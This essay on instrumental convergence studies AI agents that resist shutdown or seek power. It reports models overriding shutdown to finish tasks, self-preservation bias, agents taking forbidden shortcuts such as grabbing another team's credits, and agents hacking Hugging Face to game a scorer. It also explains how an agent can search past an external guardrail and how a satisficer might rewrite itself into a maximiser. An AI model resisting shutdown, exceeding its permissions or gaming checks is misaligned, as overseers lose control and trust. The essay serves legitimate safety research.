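This reasoning assumes that training gets close to the ideal answer, that one of the theories is near the truth, and that training never rewards the system for the effects of its answers. Suppose a town asks a predictor how likely the shops are to run out of milk. If it says 10%, people shop as usual and the chance is 10%. If it says 99%, people panic and the chance becomes 99%. Both answers are accurate, but the outcome is easier to predict when people panic. Under a standard scoring rule, where the penalty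 is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happens, the average penalty is about 0.33 for answering 10% and 0.06 for answering 99%. Training on the results of published forecasts could therefore teach a system to cause panics. Developers can avoid this by keeping a random selection of answers secret and scoring only those.

Even then, a network that predicts well during training might have goals of its own, just as a myopically trained agent might. The ideal predictor has no goals, but nobody can yet confirm that a large trained network is close to the ideal in this respect.

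A greater worry is that a good predictor is easy to turn into an agent. A short program could list possible acts, use the predictor to estimate how likely each is to get milk into the fridge, and carry out the one with the highest probability. If the estimates are 0.9 for the supermarket, 0.96 for trying both shops and 0.99 for seizing the dairy, the program seizes the dairy. The predictor is unchanged and its predictions are accurate, but together with the program it maximises over outcomes, so all the earlier reasons for such agents to seek power apply. The safety of a predictor therefore depends partly on who can use it and what they connect it to.

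Bengio and colleagues also propose using the predictor as a guardrail for other AI systems. Before an agent acts, the predictor estimates the chance that the act will cause serious harm, and the guardrail blocks the act if the chance is too high. This is a side constraint with a risk threshold, enforced from outside the agent, so the agent doesn't need to accept the rule. But small risks can still add up over many acts. Errors also matter more when a capable agent is searching for harmful plans that the guardrail will pass. If the agent can think of 10,000 such plans and the guardrail wrongly passes one in a thousand, the agent can still carry out ten of them. If it tries its plans in order of how well they serve its goal, it will carry out the first one that passes.

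## Would a capable agent keep a decision procedure that limits it?

An agent can get around a guardrail that someone else enforces by searching for plans the guardrail will allow. A limit inside the agent's own decision procedure might not last either, because the agent could find that it does better without the limit and rewrite itself, or its makers could train the limit away. Omohundro expected this kind of pressure. In *The Basic AI Drives*, he wrote that some utility function will represent a system's preferences unless the system has "vulnerabilities" that make it lose resources for nothing.

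### The coherence argument

Omohundro's idea grew into what is now called the coherence argument. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley sets it out roughly as follows:

1. An agent that doesn't act like an expected-utility maximiser is liable to follow a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than another available strategy in some respect the agent cares about and better in none.
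2. Sufficiently advanced AI agents will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI agents will act like expected-utility maximisers.

If the argument is sound, agents will tend to lose preference gaps and many other departures from maximising as they become more capable. Yudkowsky has defended versions of this argument for years. He thinks many separate theorems point to expected utility and that no rival theory has comparable support.

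The best known of these theorems is due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It shows that an agent's preferences fit expected-utility maximisation if and only if they satisfy four axioms. Thornley's theorem about shutdown also assumes two of them, completeness (having no gaps) and transitivity. The other two are:

- *Independence*: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, when it would otherwise get the same thing in both cases.
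- *Continuity*: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse.

The theorem contains no claim about losing anything. Thornley finds that none of the other results people cite supports the first premise. Some concern only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. One commenter objected that these are obviously theorems about coherence, despite Thornley's title. Thornley replied that the first premise remains unproved however one uses the word "coherence".

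Money-pump arguments take the axioms one at a time and try to show that an agent who breaks one will accept losing trades. Yudkowsky's traveller, who pays to go round in a circle, breaks transitivity. Completeness is the important axiom for designs that rely on gaps in an agent's preferences. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson offers money pumps for all four axioms, but his arguments for the other three assume completeness.

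### Trading with a robot that has gaps

Suppose the milk robot prefers fresh milk to day-old milk but ranks neither against a loaf of bread. A trader offers it the loaf for the fresh milk it is carrying, then offers day-old milk for the loaf. The robot has no preference against either swap, so it may accept both and end up with day-old milk when it could have kept the fresh milk. If it decides each swap by a coin toss, this happens a quarter of the time.

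The robot could also have refused either swap without acting against its preferences. Thornley suggests that the robot never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Once it has given up the fresh milk for the bread, it keeps the bread.

Thornley proves that this policy never makes the robot choose something it likes less than an available alternative, provided the robot's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the robot has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The policy excludes Y because Y is worse than X, so the robot must take Z. This would be a problem only if Z were worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, and a robot that looked ahead would not have given up X for a choice between two worse things.

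Memory alone does not ensure that the robot makes a series of trades that would leave it better off. Suppose it starts with day-old milk, and the trader offers bread for the milk and then fresh milk for the bread. A robot that swaps only for things it prefers turns down the bread and keeps the day-old milk, though it could have had fresh milk. To avoid this, it has to compare whole sequences of trades, reject any that ends with something worse than another would, and choose freely among the rest. Thornley calls this the Caprice Rule.

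Gustafsson argues that resolute choice, which means making a plan and keeping to it, can be irrational. In his view, whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach when it chooses. Once the robot is holding the bread, it can no longer get the fresh milk, so the fresh milk gives it no reason to refuse the day-old milk. But the two swaps together are irrational. Gustafsson holds that an irrational series of choices must include at least one irrational choice, so the mistake must be the first swap. From this he derives a general requirement to refuse such swaps, and he uses it to construct a money pump in which an agent's gaps *compel* it to take a loss.

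Gustafsson's principle has some plausibility. People who turn down a decent flat because they once missed a better one are usually making a mistake, but they give up something they want. The robot has no preference between bread and day-old milk, so it gives up nothing it prefers by keeping the bread. Thornley adds that designers need to know whether an agent can keep to a plan, and it clearly can, even if philosophers would call that irrational. Gustafsson's principle would support a prediction about AI only if it described how advanced agents will behave, and nothing in his argument shows that it does.

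The money pump may also barely apply to a POST agent, which has no preference between lives of different lengths. Thornley describes its preferences as complete in deployment, where it never has to compare one guaranteed lifespan with another.

### Can an agent gain by filling its gaps?

John Wentworth once argued that gaps in an agent's preferences were harmless, but Nate Soares persuaded him otherwise. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argue that an agent with such gaps can often do better, even by its original preferences, if it fills them in ahead of time.

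An agent with incomplete preferences can be treated as a committee whose members can each veto a change. Suppose John and David are sharing a pizza. John values anchovy at 1, mushroom at 2 and pepperoni at 3, while David values mushroom at 1, pepperoni at 2 and anchovy at 3. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but rank neither against anchovy. They have an equal chance of starting with mushroom or anchovy. They are then offered one swap, either mushroom for anchovy or anchovy for pepperoni, depending on which they have. John vetoes the first swap and David vetoes the second, so they keep what they have.

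If both give up their vetoes beforehand, they get anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time. John's average rises from 1.5 to 2 and David's from 2 to 2.5. The pair now acts on a complete ranking, with pepperoni first, then anchovy, then mushroom. If one offer is more common than the other, they can give up their vetoes with probabilities chosen so that they get pepperoni more often, mushroom less often, and anchovy as often as before. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a single agent with gaps has the same incentive to commit itself or rewrite itself, which would undermine proposals to solve the shutdown problem with gaps. They present this as an intuitive argument, not a rigorous proof.

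In the comments on the post, Thornley replies that the loss comes from the veto rule, not the gaps. In the pizza example, a pair that planned before knowing their starting pizza could see that accepting both swaps was better for both of them, and could keep to that plan without changing their preferences. An agent that couldn't foresee the trades would miss out, but it wouldn't know this, so it would have no reason to change.

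Wentworth answers that most real agents are somewhere in between, because they expect to trade but don't know what they will be offered. Thornley thinks the same rule works in this case. If there is a 50% chance that the trader will offer fresh milk for the bread, the robot can treat accepting the bread as a gamble and compare that gamble with keeping what it has.

Filling a gap doesn't always help, either. Suppose the robot has to choose between day-old milk and day-old bread. Half the time, a trader will later offer fresh milk to anyone who chose bread, and the other half, fresh bread to anyone who chose milk. If the robot chooses milk with probability *p*, it misses out on a fresher version of what it chose with probability 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), which is 0.5 whatever *p* is. Always choosing bread would help only if the trader offered fresh milk more often than fresh bread. If the offer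 were fresh milk 60% of the time, always choosing bread would reduce the chance of missing out to 40%.

Thornley concedes that a far-sighted designer, or a training process, could fill the gaps of a short-sighted agent. He also concedes that an agent with gaps may be indifferent to filling them, which he says "remains an issue". His arguments show that such an agent need not have a reason to change itself, but not that it would have a reason to avoid changing.

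### Do gaps survive repeated choices?

If an agent has to keep track of everything it has turned down, its past choices might eventually restrict it so much that it acts as if it had no gaps in its preferences. Petersen (2023) calls this trammelling and examines it formally in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, for agents that follow a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, such an agent picks any plan it finds acceptable, unless that plan was worse at an earlier stage than another plan it now finds acceptable.

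Petersen proves that no series of trades can force an agent of this kind into a sure loss, and that the agent never ends up with one by making choices that its preferences allow but don't require. This holds for an agent that reasons backwards from the end of a decision problem, even under uncertainty. It also holds for an agent that makes a new plan at every step, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The agent's preferences don't have to be fully transitive, provided they contain no cycle that includes a strict preference.

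On trammelling, Petersen gives the example of a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the water, we can predict where it will end up, because it has picked one of two acceptable plans and is carrying it out. This doesn't mean it has come to prefer water.

Unforeseen options are harder to deal with, because they can turn an arbitrary choice into a forced one. Petersen proves a limit on this effect for cases where the options fall into classes, such that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but none from different classes. However many new choices appear, the agent can still choose freely among a set that includes at least one option from each class. For example, an agent that could compare lives only if they were the same length, and had ten possible lengths, would keep at least ten options. The proof assumes that preferences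 and comparability are transitive and that no chance events occur along the way.

Wentworth objects that whether an off switch works depends on what the agent does after it has chosen a plan. If one acceptable plan ensures that someone presses the button and another ensures that nobody does, an agent that picks either and sticks to it could work against its operators from then on. Petersen replies that gaps in the agent's preferences are only one part of Thornley's proposal. They make the agent neutral about shifting probability between lifespans, and further conditions are meant to keep it from interfering with the button. But Petersen had not yet formally described an agent that combined this rule with all of those conditions. The theorems therefore rebut the claim that gaps make an agent incompetent, but they don't establish whether this particular way of planning is compatible with allowing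 shutdown.

### How hard will agents try to avoid exploitation?

The coherence argument's second premise is also doubtful. In *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2025), the philosopher Adam Bales argues that immunity to money pumps has smaller benefits and greater drawbacks than it seems. It is useful only if somebody knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right goods to trade. Such a person could usually lie to the agent or threaten it instead, and consistent preferences don't protect against either.

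An agent that spends effort making its preferences consistent has less left for other improvements, such as understanding the stock market better. Exact expected-utility calculations are also intractable when an agent represents the world in enough detail. Bales points out that many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. If Alice ranks three plans X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y, then majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Companies still use this procedure despite fierce competition.

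He also finds no true money pump for continuity. An agent that breaks this axiom might pay a penny to avoid even the smallest risk of some terrible outcome, but it gets a lower risk in return.

Bales still expects this pressure to bring capable systems closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations that they often meet and in which someone might actually exploit them. This prediction is much weaker than the original argument's, and it leaves room for limits on how an agent behaves in rare situations, such as when someone tries to switch it off.

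### Satisficers that build maximisers

A limited agent can also escape its limits by turning itself into an agent without them, even if it never loses a trade. Armstrong (2011) observes in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that a maximiser can expect at least as much utility as a satisficer with the same utility function. So if a satisficer has a plan that would reach its threshold, it could also reach the threshold by becoming a maximiser. For an agent that can rewrite its own code, this may be easier than working out a complicated plan itself.

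A commenter's example shows how a satisficer could need to rewrite itself as a maximiser. Sally accepts anything with an expected value of at least 9 paperclips. On a game show, a coin toss decides whether she gets 8 paperclips or goes on to the next round, where the host offers her 9 and, if she refuses, 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so her expected value before the toss is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. As a maximiser she would hold out for 10, which gives (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so she can reach her threshold only by rewriting herself.

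Another commenter pointed out that Sally could plan in advance to refuse the 9. Armstrong accepted this but concluded that a satisficer which chooses whole strategies would often behave like a maximiser anyway. This happens when the threshold is hard to reach. A satisficer that can easily reach its threshold has no reason to change, so the post's title is overstated. Still, a satisficer has no objection to becoming a maximiser, or to building one as a helper that might keep gathering resources after the satisficer has what it wanted.

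The agent's behaviour also depends on what the threshold applies to. In Armstrong's version it applies to expected utility, so an agent with a target of 9 paperclips would accept a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of getting 10¹⁰¹ of them. If the agent's makers counted paperclips only up to 9, it would reject that gamble. But it would then be a maximiser with a capped utility function, and like Bostrom's paperclip maker it could go on checking its work indefinitely.

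Several other limited designs also lack a reason to object:

- A quantilizer might build a maximiser if its base distribution came from the work of programmers, who often write optimising programs.
- A myopic agent gains nothing from a successor that pays off after the episode ends. If building one helps within the episode, though, the successor could keep running long afterwards.
- A neutral agent won't pay to change its attitude to shutdown, but it might accept a change that costs nothing. Thornley does not try to show that agents will preserve their willingness to shut down when they modify themselves or create new agents.

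An agent that defers to people because it is uncertain what they want has a reason to keep deferring, as long as it expects to gain by asking. A successor that never asked would then do worse by the agent's own standards.

Other agents could give an AI a further reason to modify itself. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest that an AI might change its utility function to become better at bargaining, making promises and threats, or resisting blackmail. For this to work, other agents would have to be able to observe at least part of the function. In very competitive environments, they think, such agents might end up with nearly the same utility function. This pressure need not favour agents without limits. An agent that visibly cannot break a promise is a good trading partner, and an agent that is neutral about being shut down is hard to influence by threatening shutdown.

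### Pressure from training and competition

Even if an agent has no wish to drop a limit, its developers may remove the limit while trying to improve the agent's results. Suppose a robot sent to buy milk succeeds 90% of the time if it goes only to the supermarket, and 96% of the time if it is also willing to try a second shop. If developers reward every delivery, training favours trying both shops, and a robot that started out satisfied with the supermarket will probably not stay that way. To preserve the robot's threshold for a good enough result, developers would have to stop rewarding improvements above it.

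Training can weaken a limit on an agent's decisions even if no money pump can exploit that limit. Coherence arguments measure an agent's losses by the agent's preferences, but developers care about losses by their own preferences. When an owner shuts down an agent for stealing, and the agent is neutral about how long it runs, only the owner counts the lost earnings as a loss. Developers could try to correct this by rewarding the agent for its total lifetime earnings. But agents usually earn more when they run longer, so this would also train the agent to prefer running longer, which is the preference its developers had tried to avoid.

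If ordinary training pushes models towards maximising, we might expect larger models to have more consistent preferences. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) reported such a trend in *Utility Engineering*. They asked language models to choose between pairs of described outcomes, and larger models' choices came closer to fitting a single utility function.

That is some evidence for the pressure Omohundro predicted, but a model that has to pick one of two options will always pick something. Thornley notes that a choice can't distinguish indifference from a gap in preferences unless someone also tries improving one option slightly. Gu and colleagues found order effects, so an apparent preference may partly reflect how the question was asked. Training can also create a lack of preference, as DReST did, but Cullen and colleagues' results don't show whether it would last through months of further training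 for performance.

Competition between developers makes it harder to leave a limit in place. A company that makes its agents ask before every purchase has to accept slower work, while much of the safety benefit goes to other people. Customers may switch to a rival whose agents don't ask. The pressure is greatest on limits that reduce performance every day, such as short planning horizons and constant requests for approval. A rule that makes an agent stop when its owner presses a button barely affects ordinary errands, so a company has much less to gain by removing it.

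## How do present AI agents behave when power would help them?

Most AI agents today are language models connected to tools such as a command line or a web browser, and none exactly matches any decision procedure in the theory. Developers first train a model to predict text, then usually train it to copy good example answers, to give answers that people prefer, and to get results that a program can check, such as a correct maths solution. The earlier stages resemble imitation and the last resembles maximising, but nobody knows what procedure the finished model follows, or whether it follows one consistently.

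Tests of these agents therefore can't confirm or refute theorems about maximisers. They can show whether agents take resources or evade control when doing so would help with a task, what makes this more likely, and whether the kind of training matters. The DReST and MONA experiments tested structures that researchers deliberately trained into agents, but most of the evidence below is about models that companies built for general use.

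### Shortcuts at work

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven computing tasks of the kind a remote assistant might do. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's resources, using an account with more privileges or overriding a shutdown control. In one task, the agent had to stop a budget shortfall from slowing down a cloud service. It could scale the service down and request an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. The prompt never mentioned the shortcut, so the agent had to find it among the files and tools.

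The researchers ran every task three times per model under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. Agents took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Under baseline conditions, where the shortcut was forbidden and the official route was open, agents took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs.

| Change in conditions | Compared with | Change in shortcut rate (percentage points) |
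|---|---|---|
| Official route blocked | Baseline | +15.7 |
| Shortcut permitted | Baseline | +6.2 |
| Rules made vague | Baseline | +4.8 |
| Success described as critical | Baseline | 0.0 |
| Existential language added | Success described as critical | −0.5 |
| Shortcut made useless | Shortcut permitted and useful | −7.6 |

The last row is the best evidence that agents took shortcuts because they were useful. The rules permitted the shortcut in both conditions, but agents took it in about 17 of 210 runs when it helped and in only one when it didn't. (These 18 cases count towards the 86, so the overall rate overstates how often agents broke a rule.)

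Raising the stakes did not make the agents break rules more often. If an agent weighs the value of its task against a penalty for breaking rules, it should break them more often when the task matters more, as the milk robot did when a shortage raised the value of the dairy. However, calling a task critical may not change how much weight a model gives it.

A review of the 86 cases confirmed that the agent was taking a shortcut towards its task in 83 of them. In 74 of those 83, it had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened a document that set out the relevant rules. This looks like the behaviour of a satisficer, which tries options in a fixed order and takes the first one that works rather than searching for the best plan. Models differed in what they accepted next when the official route failed. GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and said that finance would sort it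 out later, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

Agents completed 98.9% of tasks when the official route was open, so obeying the rules hardly hindered them. They completed 12% when it was blocked. In a follow-up with the two Gemini models on blocked tasks, agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Adding an approved way to report the obstacle reduced this to 4 of 18, as did a reminder of the policy. The sample is small, but the results suggest that an agent is less likely to break a rule if it has an acceptable way to fail.

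### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, tested more directly whether models resist shutdown. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

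Those models had instructions to finish the problems but no instruction to allow the shutdown. When the user's prompt included an instruction to allow it, the rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. With a further instruction to comply even if it could not finish, Grok 4's rate was still 67%. It fell to 2% only when the prompt gave allowing shutdown priority over every other instruction.

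In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda examined a similar set-up. They read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote before it acted. Whenever the model was told to allow shutdown but didn't, it had written that it needed to finish the problems or save its progress. They then varied the instructions and ran each version 1,000 times.

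| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was told | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| Allow shutdown if a warning appears | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace you | 100% |
| Shut down after finishing the task | 100% |

The first figure overstates the problem, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to hand in the answers early. With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run, out of 500 each. In a small replication published by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs with one of Palisade's prompts and in none of 100 with the clarified ones.

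Even 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. The result also depends on the prompt's wording. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's clarified prompts, some resistance remained. Thorstad stresses that Palisade tested a single task in which nobody could be seriously harmed, and that most of the persistent resistance came from one model. Those are good reasons not to infer that AI would fight shutdown during a catastrophe. But an owner can't anticipate every conflict between a task and an off switch, so an agent that stops only when its instructions put shutdown first is not very dependable.

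### Stopping on request

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, tested a wider range of work. They took a recording of an agent doing a task, cut it off partway, inserted a request to shut down, and asked a model to respond. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or carry on working. It could also check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its operator.

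The tests covered seven models and used 50 recordings from each of three sources. Two of the sources, SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, are standard sets of programming and command-line tasks, and the third, SWE-chat, contains conversations with real developers. Each model was given six versions of the request at ten positions in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests. Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

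The first three columns of figures below show how often each model failed to comply when it could check the signature. The fourth shows the same rate without a signature check. For the last column, the researchers hid a fake request in the data the agent was reading, so the agent was wrong to stop.

| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench, no check | Stopped by a fake request |
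|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Willingness to stop therefore carries a risk that the simple off-switch models leave out. Unless an agent can check who is asking, one that stops readily for its owner may also stop for anyone who can insert a sentence into a file. A signature check makes it much easier for the agent to obey real stop requests and ignore fake ones.

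The test was narrow, however. Biyani and colleagues blocked any commands the models tried to run and measured only how models responded once a request had arrived. An agent that persuaded its operator never to send a request would get a perfect score. The researchers also gave the models their goals in the recordings, so the results don't show how an agent would behave if training had given it a lasting goal.

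### Does the training method matter?

If rewarding results makes models more like maximisers, it might make them more inclined to seek power. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that Palisade's researchers have suggested reinforcement learning on maths and coding may be partly responsible for resistance to shutdown. To study whether such training makes models more inclined to seek power, Yufei He and colleagues created InstrumentalEval in 2025, a set of 76 written scenarios about behaviour such as avoiding shutdown, making copies of oneself and deceiving people.

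*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used these scenarios to track one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. Another language model judged whether each response showed the behaviour being tested.

| Point in training | Responses showing instrumental behaviour |
|---|---|
| After copying example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning from preferred and rejected answers | 38.2% |
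| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 11.8% |

The rate rose before reinforcement learning began, peaked early in it, and ended below its level after imitation. In a larger model from the same family, the rate also fell, from 35.5% after imitation to 22.4% at the end. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for correct maths or code gains little from acquiring resources or running for longer. This might not hold for a model rewarded for running a business over several months.

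The exact figures deserve little weight. At the peak, the 95% confidence interval runs from 34% to 58% because there were only 76 scenarios, and a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of responses. Alparslan and colleagues also capped every response at 1,024 tokens. If later versions of the model reasoned for longer before answering, the cap could have cut off some of their proposals.

Reasoning-trained models also score better on a different test. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a slightly better AI system should replace an older one, with each model answering once as the old system and once as the new. They counted a model as biased if it favoured keeping the old system when answering as the old one, but replacing it when answering as the new one. The ordinary version of Qwen3-30B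 did this in 76.6% of scenarios, compared with 33.2% for a version trained with reinforcement learning to reason.

Much of the gap between the two larger versions could come from reasoning before answering rather than from the training. Qwen3-8B can answer with or without reasoning first, and the same network's rate was 41.6% with reasoning and 85.6% without. A model that simply argued for whichever side it was given would also score badly, even if it had no tendency to protect itself.

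*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) reports that instructions affected instrumental behaviour more than training did. Each model received the InstrumentalEval scenarios with a short added instruction, either to put uninterrupted work first or to be transparent and accept being overridden. The ordinary 30B version of Qwen3 showed instrumental behaviour in 81.7% of responses under the first instruction and 2.8% under the second. For the reasoning version, the rates were 73.2% and 4.2%. The model trained only to predict text was harder to steer, and still showed the behaviour in 25.4% of responses under the second instruction.

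Training by example can also produce self-preserving behaviour without any reward for results. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on sample answers that argued against shutdown because it would lose unfinished work and accumulated knowledge. The models then made such arguments in new conversations, though in the transcript the paper describes, the model neither refused nor deceived anyone.

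These comparisons give little support to the claim that rewarding results always makes models more inclined to seek power. They also don't show that structure is unimportant, because none of the studies compared a maximiser with an alternative, such as a quantilizer, that had the same goal and abilities. Most of the studies also measured what models wrote about imagined situations, which may differ from what the models would do.

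### What are the agents trying to achieve?

Ambiguous instructions explain much of the resistance in Palisade's set-up, but they don't explain everything. In the SWE-chat tests, 60.8% of the failures to comply came after the signature check confirmed the request was genuine. Most of the agents that took shortcuts in the office tasks had opened the rules first, though they may not have understood them.

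Some models may have suspected a test. In Rajamanoharan and Nanda's experiment, Gemini's output raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle in 33% of the runs where it failed to comply, and in 89% of such runs when it had received advance notice. A model that thinks it is solving a puzzle may treat the shutdown as an obstacle to overcome. Suspicion could also make a model behave better than usual. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of suspicion in only 11 of their 1,680 runs, although a model can suspect a test without writing so. The agent took no shortcut in ten of those 11 runs.

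Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The average estimate was above 0.9 for the two standard task sets and 0.79 for SWE-chat with the shutdown request included. Real transcripts from ordinary use scored 0.81, so the two models found the SWE-chat tests about as natural as real work. Some of the tested models still failed to comply with the shutdown request in the SWE-chat tests.

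A tendency to persist with the task fits more of the results than a desire to survive does. In all three of Biyani and colleagues' main data sets, models failed to comply least often when the request said that the task itself had been cancelled. When models gave reasons for carrying on, they often said that the task came first or was nearly finished. Gemini always stopped when its work was already done, which is hard to explain if it valued survival for its own sake.

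People dispute whether this counts as instrumental convergence. Below Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post, one commenter argues that avoiding shutdown to finish a task is exactly the reasoning predicted in the old arguments, and that the models merely gave clear instructions more weight. A reply distinguishes this *narrow* kind, in which shutdown would prevent one particular task, from a *general* tendency to seek survival whatever the task. Omohundro's chess robot example requires only the narrow kind. The distinction still matters for design, because an agent whose goals end with its task has no reason to keep itself running afterwards, while an agent with lasting goals does.

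A narrow goal can lead to serious harm. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines how OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 worked together to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the attack was part of an effort to make an automated scorer accept cheats, and some agents described "sacrificing" themselves for the group. This suggests that the agents wanted access to get a good score and did not put their own survival first, although the investigators relied heavily on one of the models involved to analyse the records.

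According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to determine whether particular reinforcement-learning runs taught agents to misbehave. Such investigations would give more direct evidence about the effects of training than comparing finished models, which differ in many other ways.
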